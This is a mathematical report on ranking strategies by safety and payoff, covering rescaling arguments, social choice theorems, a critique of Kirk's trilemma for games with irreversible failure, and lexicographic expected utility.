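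### What the proof depends on

The proof compares strategies whose payoff is zero. If every payoff is positive, a score can multiply safety and payoff instead of adding them, for example

V = u × s¹⁰⁰⁰

This score is continuous, rewards extra safety and allows trade-offs. B scores about 36 times as much as A, and dividing all payoffs by 100 divides both scores by 100. To offset a fall in safety from 0.990 to 0.989, the payoff must be multiplied by about 2.75, whether it starts at 10 or at 10,000. The increase needed is therefore a percentage of the payoff and doesn't depend on the payoff's unit. But at a payoff of zero every strategy scores zero, however safe it is, so the condition on equal payoffs fails there.

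This way out fails if adding the same constant to every payoff must also leave the ranking unchanged, as Kirk requires. Payoffs can then shrink towards any number, such as 500, and the proof works at that payoff just as it did at zero.

The argument also requires the score to be continuous. If payoffs are never negative, let V be u × s¹⁰⁰⁰ when the payoff is positive and s − 1 when it is zero. This score meets the other conditions and still trades safety for payoff. It drops abruptly when the payoff reaches zero, so the step in which k shrinks to zero fails.

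### Is the unit of payoff arbitrary?

The unit of payoff is arbitrary. This is the usual defence of separate rescaling, but it justifies only joint rescaling. In expected utility theory, the utilities of failure and of ordinary payoffs share a unit because both come from the same person's choices between lotteries. Suppose payoffs are in dollars and someone finds A exactly as good as a strategy with safety 0.989 and a payoff of $110. This person wants $100 for an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, so M is $100,000. If payoffs are in cents, M becomes 10 million, but the person's judgement is the same.

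Dividing payoffs by 100 while leaving M unchanged represents a real fall in payoffs. A now pays 10 cents and B pays $10, so B's advantage shrinks from $990 to $9.90. Someone who took the extra risk for $990 may well refuse it for $9.90. Requiring them to choose the same way in both cases assumes something substantial about how much risk is worth taking, and the fact that units are arbitrary doesn't support that assumption.

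Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, make this distinction for rules that rank options by how well off each option leaves different people. They build on the economist Amartya Sen's 1977 remark that doubling everyone's welfare numbers could mean either that everyone is better off or that the unit is half as large.

In their example, option x gives two people utilities of 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. Society ranks options by total utility if everyone reaches a minimum of 25, and otherwise prefers the option whose worst-off person does better. Option x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's actual welfare halves, x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 each. Someone now falls below the minimum under x, so y wins. If society then halves the unit of measurement, the utilities return to their original numbers, but the minimum becomes 50 and y still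 wins. The same numbers produce opposite rankings because they describe different levels of welfare. The minimum has to change with the unit, just as M does.

Morreau and Weymark therefore require a ranking to stay the same only when the numbers and the measurement scale change together. This condition excludes no ranking by itself, because it allows any ranking for payoffs in dollars and then determines the matching ranking for payoffs in cents. Nebel, in *Utils and Shmutils*, similarly traces the restrictive versions of the requirement to the mistake of applying scores to bare numbers, such as 1 and 2, instead of quantities with units, such as 1 util and 2 utils.

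Separate rescaling is more reasonable when nothing connects payoffs to failure. An analyst who has asked someone only about lotteries with no risk of failure can work out that person's utilities for ordinary payoffs but learns nothing about M, and so would have to make up any trade-off with safety.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from those for which the information is merely unavailable. M usually seems to be merely unavailable, since asking the person one more question would reveal it. If they reply that no payoff could make up for any extra risk, they put safety strictly first because of what they value.

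### Dividing payoffs by their range

An analyst can make payoffs independent of their unit by rescaling them so that the lowest available payoff is 0 and the highest is 1. This restores trade-offs between safety and payoffs, but the ranking of two strategies then depends on which other strategies are available.

The payoffs of A, B and C run from 10 to 1,000, a range of 990. On the new scale, A's payoff is 0, C's is about 0.002 and B's is 1. Suppose the penalty on this scale is 500. Adding a strategy D with a safety level of only 0.900 and a payoff of 10,000 stretches the range to 9,990.

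| Strategy | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.990, 10) | −5.000 | −5.000 |
| B (0.989, 1000) | −4.500 | −5.401 |
| C (0.990, 12) | −4.998 | −4.9998 |
| D (0.900, 10,000) | not available | −49.000 |

Adding D moves B from first place to below A, even though D itself comes last by a wide margin. In the original units, the penalty rises from 500 × 990 = 495,000 to 500 × 9,990 = 4,995,000, and B beats A only if the penalty is below 990,000.

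The collapse proof doesn't apply to this method because the score is no longer a fixed function of safety and payoff. The method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility), which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on information about those two. Roberts describes the same problem in the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each voter's worst option 0 points, the next worst 1, and so on. The Borda count uses these rankings to estimate how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, but the estimate depends on how many other options the voter places between them.

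If the analyst chooses the range in advance, say from $0 to $1,000, the ranking doesn't depend on which strategies are available. But switching from dollars to cents changes the range to 0 to 100,000 cents, so this is joint rescaling again. The analyst still has to justify the choice of range and penalty.

Wolfert objects that giving criteria the same range doesn't give them a common unit. A tenth of the cost scale and a tenth of the safety scale need not matter equally. The objection is sound, but it also applies to Wolfert's own method, which converts each criterion into preferences on a scale from 0 to 100, anchored at the least and most preferred levels. The method then normalises the preferences again and takes a weighted sum. A weighted sum trades one criterion for another at fixed rates, whatever its inputs represent, so the rates still need a justification.

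### Criteria in place of voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and its results also apply to combining criteria. Safety and payoff each give a ranking of the available strategies, as two voters would. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel give the example of how democratic a country is, which depends on its elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and more.

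The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and have no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

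Sen (1970) replaced individual rankings with utility numbers and defined the information in them by which transformations must leave the social ranking unchanged. Cardinal utility doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each person's zero and unit can change separately. By independence, a comparison of two options uses only two numbers from each person. Changing the zero and unit can turn those numbers into any other two in the same order, so 10 and 1000 can become 0 and 1, or 5 and 5.01. Since only their order matters, Arrow's theorem applies again. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider comparisons between people the most promising way to escape it.

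d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that giving the criteria a common zero does not help while their units remain separate. Suppose the ranking must stay the same when any one criterion is multiplied by a positive number, and when the same number is added to all criteria. Dividing payoffs by 5, adding 1 to both safety and payoff, and then multiplying payoffs by 5 adds 1 to safety and 5 to payoff overall. The ranking must therefore also stay the same when the zeros move by different amounts.

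A common unit does help, even if the zeros remain separate. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the ranking must then follow the plain sum of utilities, provided that an option also wins whenever it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. Their proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, reduces any two options with equal sums to the same numbers. Take (3, 5) and (8, 0):

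1. Put each pair in increasing order, which gives (3, 5) and (0, 8). Swapping people makes no difference, so this is allowed.
2. Subtract the smaller number in each position, 0 and then 5, which gives (3, 0) and (0, 3). The zeros are arbitrary, so this is allowed too.
3. Put the pairs in order again. Both are now (0, 3), so the original options must tie.

Nobody would want to require that swapping safety and payoff makes no difference. Roberts reports that without this requirement, a common unit leads to weighted sums. The penalty score is a weighted sum with a weight of M on safety and 1 on payoff. Its common unit comes from a judgement such as "$100 makes up for an extra one-in-a-thousand risk."

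Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, study continuous rankings when each person's utility has a fixed zero but its own unit. If all utilities are positive, the ranking must follow a product of utilities raised to various powers, like the score u × s¹⁰⁰⁰. If utilities can take any value, one person's utility must determine the whole ranking, and options that give that person equal utility must tie. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof of this dictatorship result.

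| What the numbers have in common | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing, whether they are ordinal or cardinal | Dictatorship |
| The zero, which can shift for everyone together | Dictatorship |
| The unit | Weighted sums |
| Levels, but not differences | Rule by one person or one position, such as the worst-off |
| A fixed zero, with all numbers positive | Weighted products, if the ranking is continuous |

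Arrow's theorem does not determine how to rank two options when the dictator is indifferent between them. D'Aspremont and Gevers require an option to win if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. With two criteria, the other criterion must therefore break the dictator's ties, which gives a lexicographic order. With more criteria, repeating this reasoning for the remaining ones gives a serial dictatorship, in which each criterion decides only when all those before it are tied.

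Comparing levels makes less sense for criteria than for people, because it would mean deciding whether a safety level of 0.990 is higher or lower than a payoff of 10.

### Preferences that ignore the size of differences

If we can rescale safety and payoff separately, a comparison between two strategies can depend only on which is better on each criterion, not by how much. In *Noncompensatory Preferences*, Fishburn (1976) proves that preferences of this kind must be lexicographic if they are complete and transitive and every criterion has at least three strictly ranked levels. The proof doesn't assume continuity or a real-valued score.

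Three levels are enough to show why two criteria can't balance each other. Suppose that an advantage on one criterion exactly offsets an advantage on the other, and compare

- X = (2, 3)
- Y = (3, 1)
- Z = (1, 2)

X and Y tie because each is better on one criterion, and Y and Z tie for the same reason. By transitivity, X and Z should tie, but X is better than Z on both criteria. One criterion must therefore always outweigh the other.

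The contradiction doesn't arise with only two levels, high and low, because ranking options by how many criteria are high is consistent and isn't lexicographic. With three criteria and three levels, letting the majority of criteria decide can produce a cycle: (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1).

Safety and payoff usually have far more than three levels, so by Fishburn's theorem, preferences that ignore the size of differences must put one of them strictly first. The theorem allows either order, including payoff first with safety used only to break ties.

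### When only payoffs have an arbitrary unit

Safety is a probability, so there is little reason to let its scale change. Roberts's result for a one-person society fits this case better. The person has a cardinal utility, and the options also differ in some other respect, such as how much coercion they involve. Under independence, the ranking of any two options can again use only the order of the person's two utilities, so it either follows the person's preference or ignores it. The size of a utility gain can never be weighed against a difference in coercion.

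For safety and payoff, this means that for any two safety levels, either the safer strategy always ranks higher or the one with the higher payoff does. Strict priority for safety meets this condition, but so do other rankings. One puts all strategies with a safety level of at least 0.99 above the rest and ranks the strategies within each group by payoff. No rescaling of payoffs changes this ranking. It isn't continuous, since a tiny loss of safety at 0.99 can outweigh any payoff, and it ignores differences in safety within each group.

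Roberts shows that trade-offs become possible again if there is an independent yardstick for utility. The ranking can then add a number to each option's total utility to reflect the option's other characteristics. Replacing utility with payoff and using −M(1 − s) as that number gives the penalty score.

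## Games that can end in permanent failure: a proposed trilemma

This report has so far treated strict priority for safety as optional. Kirk argues that in games with permanent failure, anyone who refuses to invent payoffs for the time after failure is already committed to it. He also proposes a trilemma, in which a single score must lack at least one of three reasonable properties. Theorem and proposition numbers below are from the February 2026 version of his paper.

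The argument for priority fails on an example with two strategies, and one of the trilemma's properties does not contribute to the conflict. Kirk is right, however, that a score's ranking can depend heavily on the payoff it assigns to failure.

### Survival at every horizon

In Kirk's games failure is permanent, or "absorbing". He describes a strategy's safety with a continuation profile, a list of survival probabilities

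(c₁, c₂, c₃, …)

where cₙ is the probability that the game is still running after period n. A strategy that risks failure with probability 0.1 in the first period and never again has the profile (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …). The entries can only fall or stay the same, and they approach the safety level s.

Kirk compares profiles lexicographically. He finds the earliest horizon at which two strategies' chances of survival differ and ranks the one with the better chance higher, whatever happens later. He compares payoffs only if the profiles agree at every horizon, averaging them over histories in which failure never happens. He calls this procedure continuation–performance decomposition.

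This order can disagree with strict priority for the safety level. Take two strategies:

- G = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …)
- H = (0.89, 0.89, 0.89, …)

Kirk's order puts G first because 0.9 is greater than 0.89, even though G eventually fails half the time and H only 11% of the time. The order also depends on how long a period is. If each period becomes twice as long, the old second entry becomes the new first one. G's profile is then (0.5, 0.5, …) and H's is still (0.89, 0.89, …), so H ranks first, although the strategies have not changed. This reversal cannot happen if one strategy is at least as safe as the other at every horizon.

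The tie-breaking payoff has limits too. It excludes anything earned in a history that ends in failure, even if the failure comes after a century of high payoffs. It also requires some chance of surviving forever. A firm that faces a 1% risk of bankruptcy every year, whatever it does, is certain to go bankrupt eventually, so there are no surviving histories to average over.

### The argument for priority

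Ordinary expected utility needs a number for every outcome, including failure, and Kirk objects that nothing in the rules of the game supplies one. His Theorem 1 derives the lexicographic order from three conditions:

- Failure-completion invariance: changing the payoffs assigned after failure does not change the ranking.
- Survival locality: two strategies that behave identically whenever they survive are equally good.
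- Local expected-utility coherence: strategies with the same continuation profile rank by their expected payoff conditional on survival.

A small game is enough to test the theorem. One player presses either a safe button, which gives a payoff of 10, or a fatal button, which ends the game. One strategy presses the fatal button with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Under either strategy, a player who survives has pressed the safe button and collected 10, so the two strategies behave identically conditional on survival. By survival locality, they are equally good. But they survive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, so Kirk's order ranks one above the other, which violates survival locality, one of the conditions Kirk derives the order from.

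A different ranking meets all three conditions, at least among strategies with some chance of surviving. It gives each strategy a single real-valued score, its expected payoff conditional on survival. This score uses no payoffs after failure, gives both strategies in the button game a 10, and agrees with expected utility when profiles are the same. But it gives safety no weight, so it ranks a strategy that survives 1% of the time and then yields 11 above one that survives 99% of the time and then yields 10.

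Kirk could restrict survival locality to strategies with equal chances of survival. That would remove the contradiction, but none of the three conditions would then make a safer strategy better than a riskier one, so Kirk would have to add the priority of safety as a further assumption.

Someone who really does refuse to put a value on failure ends up with gaps in their ranking. Let z be the unknown payoff of failure, and return to A (0.990, 10), B (0.989, 1000) and C (0.990, 12). Their expected payoffs are

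- A: 10 + 0.010z
- B: 1000 + 0.011z
- C: 12 + 0.010z

C beats A for every z. But A beats B only if z is below −990,000, so a person who leaves z open has no basis for ranking A against B. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) studies rankings of this kind, in which one option is at least as good as another exactly when every utility function in a set gives it at least as high an expected utility. To rank A above B, the person must rule out every z of −990,000 or more. If safety gaps can be arbitrarily small while payoff gaps stay the same, always ranking the safer option higher requires ruling out every finite z. That is a strong view about how bad failure is, and a person does not express it by declining to assign failure a value.

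### Propositions 4 and 5

The trilemma concerns a sequence of scores V¹, V², V³, …, which might use larger and larger penalties. Proposition 4 imposes three conditions on every score: a safer strategy always scores higher, multiplying payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the ranking, and the score is continuous in the continuation profile and the conditional payoff. Kirk concludes that such scores cannot trade small advantages in safety against large advantages in payoff at any finite rate.

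But the first of these conditions is already strict priority, since it applies whatever the payoffs are. It leaves no trade-off for the others to rule out. Kirk's proof sketch relies on rescaling. It observes that rescaling payoffs preserves the order of equally safe strategies, and concludes that no rule can trade safety for payoff between strategies that are not equally safe. That doesn't follow. (The earlier proof about separate rescaling does reach a conclusion of this kind, but it has to shrink the payoffs to a common value and use continuity.)

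Proposition 5 replaces strict priority with what Kirk calls vanishing-gap priority. This requires that, for every ε above zero, there is a point in the sequence after which the safer of two strategies always scores higher, provided that their survival probabilities differ by at most ε at every horizon. The proposition assumes vanishing-gap priority, continuity and rescaling, but its conclusion restates the definition of vanishing-gap priority with Δ in place of ε. The proof takes the point that the definition provides and uses neither continuity nor rescaling.

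Vanishing-gap priority is also much stronger than it sounds. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so setting ε to 1 covers every pair of strategies. From some point in the sequence onwards, every score must therefore put safety strictly first, whatever the size of the gap.

Growing penalties do not meet this requirement, because any finite penalty fails to put safety first when the safety gap is small enough. If payoffs are bounded, penalty scores could meet the opposite requirement that, for every ε, scores late enough in the sequence put safety first when the gap is *at least* ε.

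### The trilemma

Kirk's trilemma is that no single real-valued score can combine payoff-scale invariance, continuity and vanishing-gap priority. As stated, it has a simple counterexample. Let every score in the sequence be

V = c₁/2 + c₂/4 + c₃/8 + …

This score is continuous, and it rises whenever survival improves at one horizon without getting worse at another. Rescaling payoffs cannot affect it because it does not depend on them. However, it lacks payoff sensitivity, which Kirk defines separately.

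If payoff sensitivity is required, scale invariance is unnecessary. The earlier proof for continuous scores V(s, u) did not use scale invariance, and it still works when the continuation profile replaces s. If rich enough strategies are available, every score late enough in the sequence assigns the same number to strategies with the same profile, whatever their payoffs.

This conclusion is stronger than Kirk's. Proposition 5 makes payoffs irrelevant when comparing strategies that differ in safety. Continuity also makes them irrelevant when strategies are exactly tied in safety, where payoffs determine the ranking in Kirk's order. This holds for each late score separately, so the result doesn't depend on the limit. The conflicting properties are continuity, priority and payoff sensitivity.

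This reasoning takes "safer" to mean at least as likely to survive at every horizon and more likely at some horizon. If it means Kirk's lexicographic comparison instead, continuity and priority can contradict each other even when the score ignores payoffs. The profile (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, …) must score above (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, …), but raising the first entry of the second profile by any amount, however small, must make it score higher than the first. A continuous score cannot do both, so no score meets both conditions if such profiles are available.

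Kirk says that his results are conditional and lists several coherent alternatives. Bounded or exponential utility gives up scale invariance, discontinuous criteria give up continuity, and thresholds or satisficing rules (which accept any option that is good enough) give up vanishing-gap priority.

Because scale invariance has no role in the conflict, giving it up achieves nothing by itself. Suppose payoffs are never negative and we replace u with u/(1 + u), which never reaches 1. The score

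u/(1 + u) − M(1 − s)

now ranks A above B for any M above about 90, where the ordinary penalty score needed 990,000. It puts safety first whenever the safety gap is at least 1/M. Below that, payoffs can still win. Exponential utility, such as 1 − e⁻ᵘ, is also bounded when payoffs are non-negative, and the same thing happens. These scores are perfectly usable, but they avoid the conflict by giving up priority for small gaps.

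The other two alternatives are possible. A discontinuous score can respond to payoffs, though only at countably many safety levels if it depends on s and u. A rule can also require a safety level of at least 0.99 and then rank strategies by payoff alone. This rule ranks C above a strategy with safety 0.991 and payoff 10, which strict priority would not allow.

### Growing penalties and the lexicographic order

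Theorem 3 separately supports Kirk's order. According to the theorem, the order describes what happens in ordinary games as the penalty for failure grows without limit. A one-player game with a choice between strategies G and H is enough to check this.

A penalty on the whole continuation profile has to combine the risks at different horizons. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weighted losses are

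- G: (1/2 × 0.10) + (1/2 × 0.50) = 0.30
- H: (1/2 × 0.11) + (1/2 × 0.11) = 0.11

The second 1/2 in each line is the combined weight of all horizons after the first. If G has a payoff of 100 and H has a payoff of 5, their scores are 100 − 0.30M and 5 − 0.11M. H scores higher whenever M exceeds 95/0.19 = 500, and its lead grows with M. Kirk's order ranks G above H, so it is not the limit of these rankings.

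The theorem still fails with other weights. Suppose the player incurs the penalty once, in the period when failure occurs, and discounts it by a factor δ for each period of delay. G then loses 0.1 + 0.4δ and H loses 0.11, in units of M. G does better only if δ is below 0.025, so the player would have to value a loss in the next period at less than a fortieth of the same loss now. Even then, other pairs of profiles would produce the same disagreement, because if later horizons have any fixed positive weight, a large loss there outweighs a small enough lead at the first horizon.

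Part of the theorem is correct. If one strategy is at least as safe as another at every horizon and safer at some, its weighted loss is lower, so it ranks higher when the penalty is large enough. But when each strategy is safer than the other at some horizon, Kirk's order and the penalties can rank them differently.

A companion paper, *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2025), gives a case where a finite penalty is enough to make players avoid failure. It models a relationship in which one party extracts value from another that cannot leave, such as a powerful state and its client. Extracting too much can cause permanent collapse. Kirk assumes that a safe action is always available, that payoffs in each period lie between −ū and ū, and that every unsafe action causes collapse with probability at least p* > 0. Under these assumptions, no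 equilibrium of the game risks collapse once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold.

The proof compares the payoffs of a single period. An unsafe action yields at most ū − Mp* and a safe one yields at least −ū, so the safe one is better if

M > 2ū/p*

But an unsafe action might also raise payoffs in later periods, which this comparison leaves out. If the player discounts each period by δ, total payoffs lie between −ū/(1 − δ) and ū/(1 − δ), and it is sufficient that

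M > 2ū/((1 − δ)p*)

With ū = 10, p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.9, the correction raises the required penalty from 2,000 to 20,000. The penalty is still finite, so the result still holds.

The formula gives a finite penalty only if the minimum risk p* is above zero. If some unsafe actions carry risks of one in a million, one in a billion and so on without limit, p* is zero. The result concerns only which actions players choose, not the ranking of every pair of strategies.

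### Payoffs assigned after failure

Kirk's main illustration is a bank run. In each period, depositors either withdraw a promised amount d or leave their money in, and the bank fails permanently when its reserves run out. Depositors whose money is still in the bank at that point receive a smaller liquidation payoff, ℓ. Some depositors are "weak", meaning that waiting costs them more.

Suppose the reserves can cover only one more withdrawal. Kirk shows that a weak depositor with waiting cost c, who believes the bank will fail with probability q even if they stay, should withdraw if

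d > (1 − q)(d − c) + q(ℓ − c)

This simplifies to c + q(d − ℓ) > 0, which is always true for a weak depositor because waiting is costly and liquidation pays less than d. With d at 100, ℓ at 60, c at 1 and q at 0.05, withdrawing gives 100 and staying gives 97. A strong depositor with no waiting cost would get 98 by staying, so they should also withdraw. The inequality therefore does not hold only for the weak depositors, whom Kirk describes as having a veto over the bank's survival.

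The calculation is also ordinary expected utility, including a payoff after failure. It favors withdrawing, whereas strict priority for the bank's survival would favor staying, since the bank is certain to fail if the depositor withdraws and has a 95% chance of surviving if the depositor stays. ℓ is the amount that a depositor actually receives from a failed bank, so it isn't an arbitrary number.

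Kirk's concern is well founded in other models, which leave the payoff after failure unspecified. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that the agent then acts as if death were a state with a payoff of zero forever, although the model doesn't specify that payoff.

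Whether the agent avoids death depends on the sign of the other rewards. Suppose a version of the agent knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. It avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks such actions out if rewards are always negative. Because death stays at zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent that avoided death seek it. This is the separate rescaling described in the previous section, since it moves the zero of ordinary payoffs but leaves the value of failure unchanged.

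The same convention, a value of zero after termination, is standard in practical reinforcement learning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this value is too low if rewards are always positive and too high if they are always negative, so it biases learning in ways that users may not expect.

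An example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. At each step, an agent picks one of two actions. The cautious action gives a reward of 1 and carries no risk. The risky action offers a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have a weight of 1/2ᵗ.

Always choosing the cautious action is worth 1. If the interaction pays z per step after it has ended, always choosing the risky action is worth

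2/3 + 2z/3

The cautious policy is therefore better only if z is below 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter discuss several ways to handle the missing future. One is to treat the end as death and award nothing more. Another is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst rewards the environment allows, which here are 1 per step. A third is to renormalise, scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, so that the agent plans as if the interaction never ended.

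| Treatment of the missing future | Cautious policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with nothing more to gain | 1 | 2/3 | Cautious |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Renormalised probabilities | 1 | 2 | Risky |

The risky policy is certain to end the interaction eventually, but it ranks first in two of the three rows. It falls short in the row for death only because its reward is too small. If the reward for the risky action were 4 instead of 2, the policy would be worth 4/3 and would rank first there too. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and they leave open which treatment is right.

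This doubt does not arise when the modeller can say what failure is worth and to whom. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that compete to advance a technology at the risk of a disaster that permanently eliminates all their payoffs. With perfect information about each other's progress, competing firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. Zero is a natural value for ruin here because the model is about what firms earn. A regulator who also counted the harm to everyone else would need a different number and might rank the stopping points differently.

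## Lexicographic orderings: safety first, payoff to break ties

If safety varies continuously, no single number can represent strict priority, but two numbers can. A lexicographic ordering gives each strategy the pair (safety, payoff) and compares payoffs only when safety is equal. This ranks the strategies in the running example correctly, from best to worst: C (0.990, 12), A (0.990, 10), B (0.989, 1000). Both numbers are expected values, so this approach keeps most of expected utility theory. Its main drawback is that payoffs seldom affect the ranking, because strategies are rarely exactly equal in safety.

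### Hausner's theorem

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947. Hausner worked out the theory in 1954, dropping the continuity axiom and keeping completeness, transitivity and independence. Anyone whose preferences meet these three axioms ranks lotteries as if they had an ordered list of utility functions. They compare expected values under the first function, move to the next if those are equal, and so on. Any such list also produces preferences that meet the three axioms. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has only one function.

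Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a geometric proof for finitely many outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes: failure, a payoff of 10 and a payoff of 12. The chance of failure and the chance of 12 together describe a lottery completely, so each lottery is a point in a plane. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Collect all the directions of movement that make a lottery better. By independence, a direction that improves one lottery improves every other lottery that can move that way.
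2. Under strict priority, these are the directions that lower the chance of failure, plus the one that leaves it unchanged and raises the chance of 12. They fill half the plane and half of the line at its edge.
3. That line separates better directions from worse ones, which gives the first utility function: 0 for failure and 1 for anything else.
4. Moves along the line don't change the chance of failure. There, a higher chance of 12 is better, which gives the second function.

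A lottery over n outcomes has n − 1 free probabilities, so the space of lotteries has n − 1 dimensions. Each new function uses up at least one of them, so the list never needs more than n − 1 functions.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list of functions may have to be infinite too. For example, someone facing an endless series of possible disasters might first minimise the chance of disaster 1, then that of disaster 2, and so on. Ranking lotteries over just the first n disasters takes n − 1 functions, so no finite list is long enough for the whole series.

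Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, points out that Hausner's method gives no information about the length of the list in general. In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1971) gives a more direct derivation from preference intervals, each of which contains everything ranked between two options. Fishburn sorts the intervals into classes and shows that the classes correspond to the levels of the list. In the running example, everything between A and C has a safety level of 0.990 and a payoff between 10 and 12. The interval between B and A can contain strategies with any payoff, such as one with a safety level of 0.9895 and a payoff of a billion. The first kind of interval corresponds to the payoff level of the list, and the second to the safety level.

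Fishburn needed an extra axiom to guarantee a finite list, and Nakamura replaces it with one stated purely in terms of preferences. A strategy with safety 0.991 and payoff 0 ranks above C. Mixing even a tiny chance of it into A gives something safer than C, and therefore better. In that sense, the step from C up to this strategy is infinitely larger than the step from A to C. Nakamura's axiom limits how many times in a row the steps can shrink like this down the ranking. If it can happen only once, two functions are enough.

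### Which changes to the numbers are harmless

An ordinary cardinal utility is fixed except for its zero and unit. A lexicographic pair allows more freedom. Safety s and payoff u can become

s′ = as + b

u′ = du + cs + e

where a and d are positive and b, c and e can be any numbers. In matrix notation, the pair is multiplied by

| | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| s′ | a | 0 |
| u′ | c | d |

and then shifted by b and e. A matrix with only zeros above its diagonal is lower triangular, and Hausner's utilities are unique up to transformations of this kind with positive numbers on the diagonal.

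The coefficient of u in s′ must be zero because if s′ included even a small multiple of u, a large enough payoff could outweigh a loss of safety. The number c doesn't change the ordering because payoffs are compared only between equally safe strategies, and cs is the same for both.

Since a and d are independent, payoffs can change from dollars to cents without any adjustment to safety.

The freedom to choose c also makes the payoff assigned to failure irrelevant. Setting d = 1, c = M and e = −M turns the second number into the penalty score, so the pair becomes

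(s, u − M(1 − s))

This pair gives the same ranking for every M, including negative values that reward failure. Someone who is reluctant, like Kirk, to invent a payoff for failure can therefore rank strategies lexicographically without one, if they accept strict priority as an assumption. Blume and colleagues describe an example by Chipman in which an investor minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The second function gives ruin a value of −1, but any other number would produce the same ranking.

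Dividing payoff by safety, as Kirk does, also preserves the ranking, but the result is no longer an expected value. Suppose one strategy is perfectly safe and pays 10, and another survives half the time and pays 20 when it does. An even mixture of the two survives with probability 0.75 and has an expected payoff of 10, counting failures as zero. Its average payoff when it survives is 10/0.75, or about 13.3, whereas an expected value would be 15, the average of 10 and 20.

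### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utility functions a particular person needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show in their Theorem 5 that a person with a single infinitely bad outcome needs exactly two. They assume only Hausner's three axioms, Safety First, continuity among safe lotteries, and at least two safe outcomes that are not equally good.

Continuity among the safe lotteries gives them an ordinary utility function, v. The pair of utilities is then

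- (0, v) for a safe outcome
- (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome

A lottery that is safe with probability s, and has an average utility of v when safe, gets the pair (s − 1, sv). The second number is the average payoff with failures counted as zero. Shakerinava and colleagues describe it in words as the expected utility given safety, but their formula includes the factor s, as it must for the number to be an expected value.

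Two numbers are still enough for several kinds of failure if they are all equally bad. A third is needed if one kind is infinitely worse than another, and that other kind is infinitely worse than any ordinary outcome. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a similar theorem for preferences that are continuous within one set of options and treat options outside it as incommensurable.

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem as if a finite list were always enough, but it may not be when there are infinitely many outcomes. This doesn't affect their result for a single unsafe outcome, because they prove it by constructing the two functions directly.

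### Decisions that unfold over time

The same paper extends the result to sequences of events, such as annual profits that might end in bankruptcy. This requires a further axiom, memorylessness, under which past events don't change how the person ranks possible futures unless one of those events was terminal, meaning that nothing after it matters.

Let s and u be the safety and payoff of whatever follows an event e. If e is neither unsafe nor terminal, the whole sequence beginning with e has

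safety = s

payoff = s × r(e) + γ(e) × u

Here r(e) is the reward from the event and γ(e) is a positive discount factor. An unsafe event has safety 0 and payoff 0, and a safe terminal event has safety 1 and payoff r(e).

Suppose a firm earns 10 this year, and next year it has a 0.9 chance of surviving and earning 50. Next year's safety is 0.9 and its payoff is 45. Without discounting, the total payoff is

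0.9 × 10 + 45 = 54

This equals 0.9 × 60, so the firm gets credit for this year's 10 only if it survives next year.

The formula never discounts safety, so failure in year 50 is as bad as failure in year 1. Any sequence of events either includes the failure or doesn't, and adding a harmless event at the beginning can't make a later failure count for less.

Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent has four steps to move between neighbouring states. Some states offer rewards, and leaving the green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 chance of disaster each time. From the green state, the agent should go left because that is safer, even though the rewards are higher on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent should go right for the higher total reward. The agent must track safety and reward separately, because no single running total is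 enough for these decisions.

By their Theorem 7, a finite decision process of this kind has a stationary, deterministic policy that is lexicographically best from every starting state. The proof works one level at a time, keeping only the actions in each state that are best for the first number and then solving the smaller problem that remains for the next. In constrained decision processes, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

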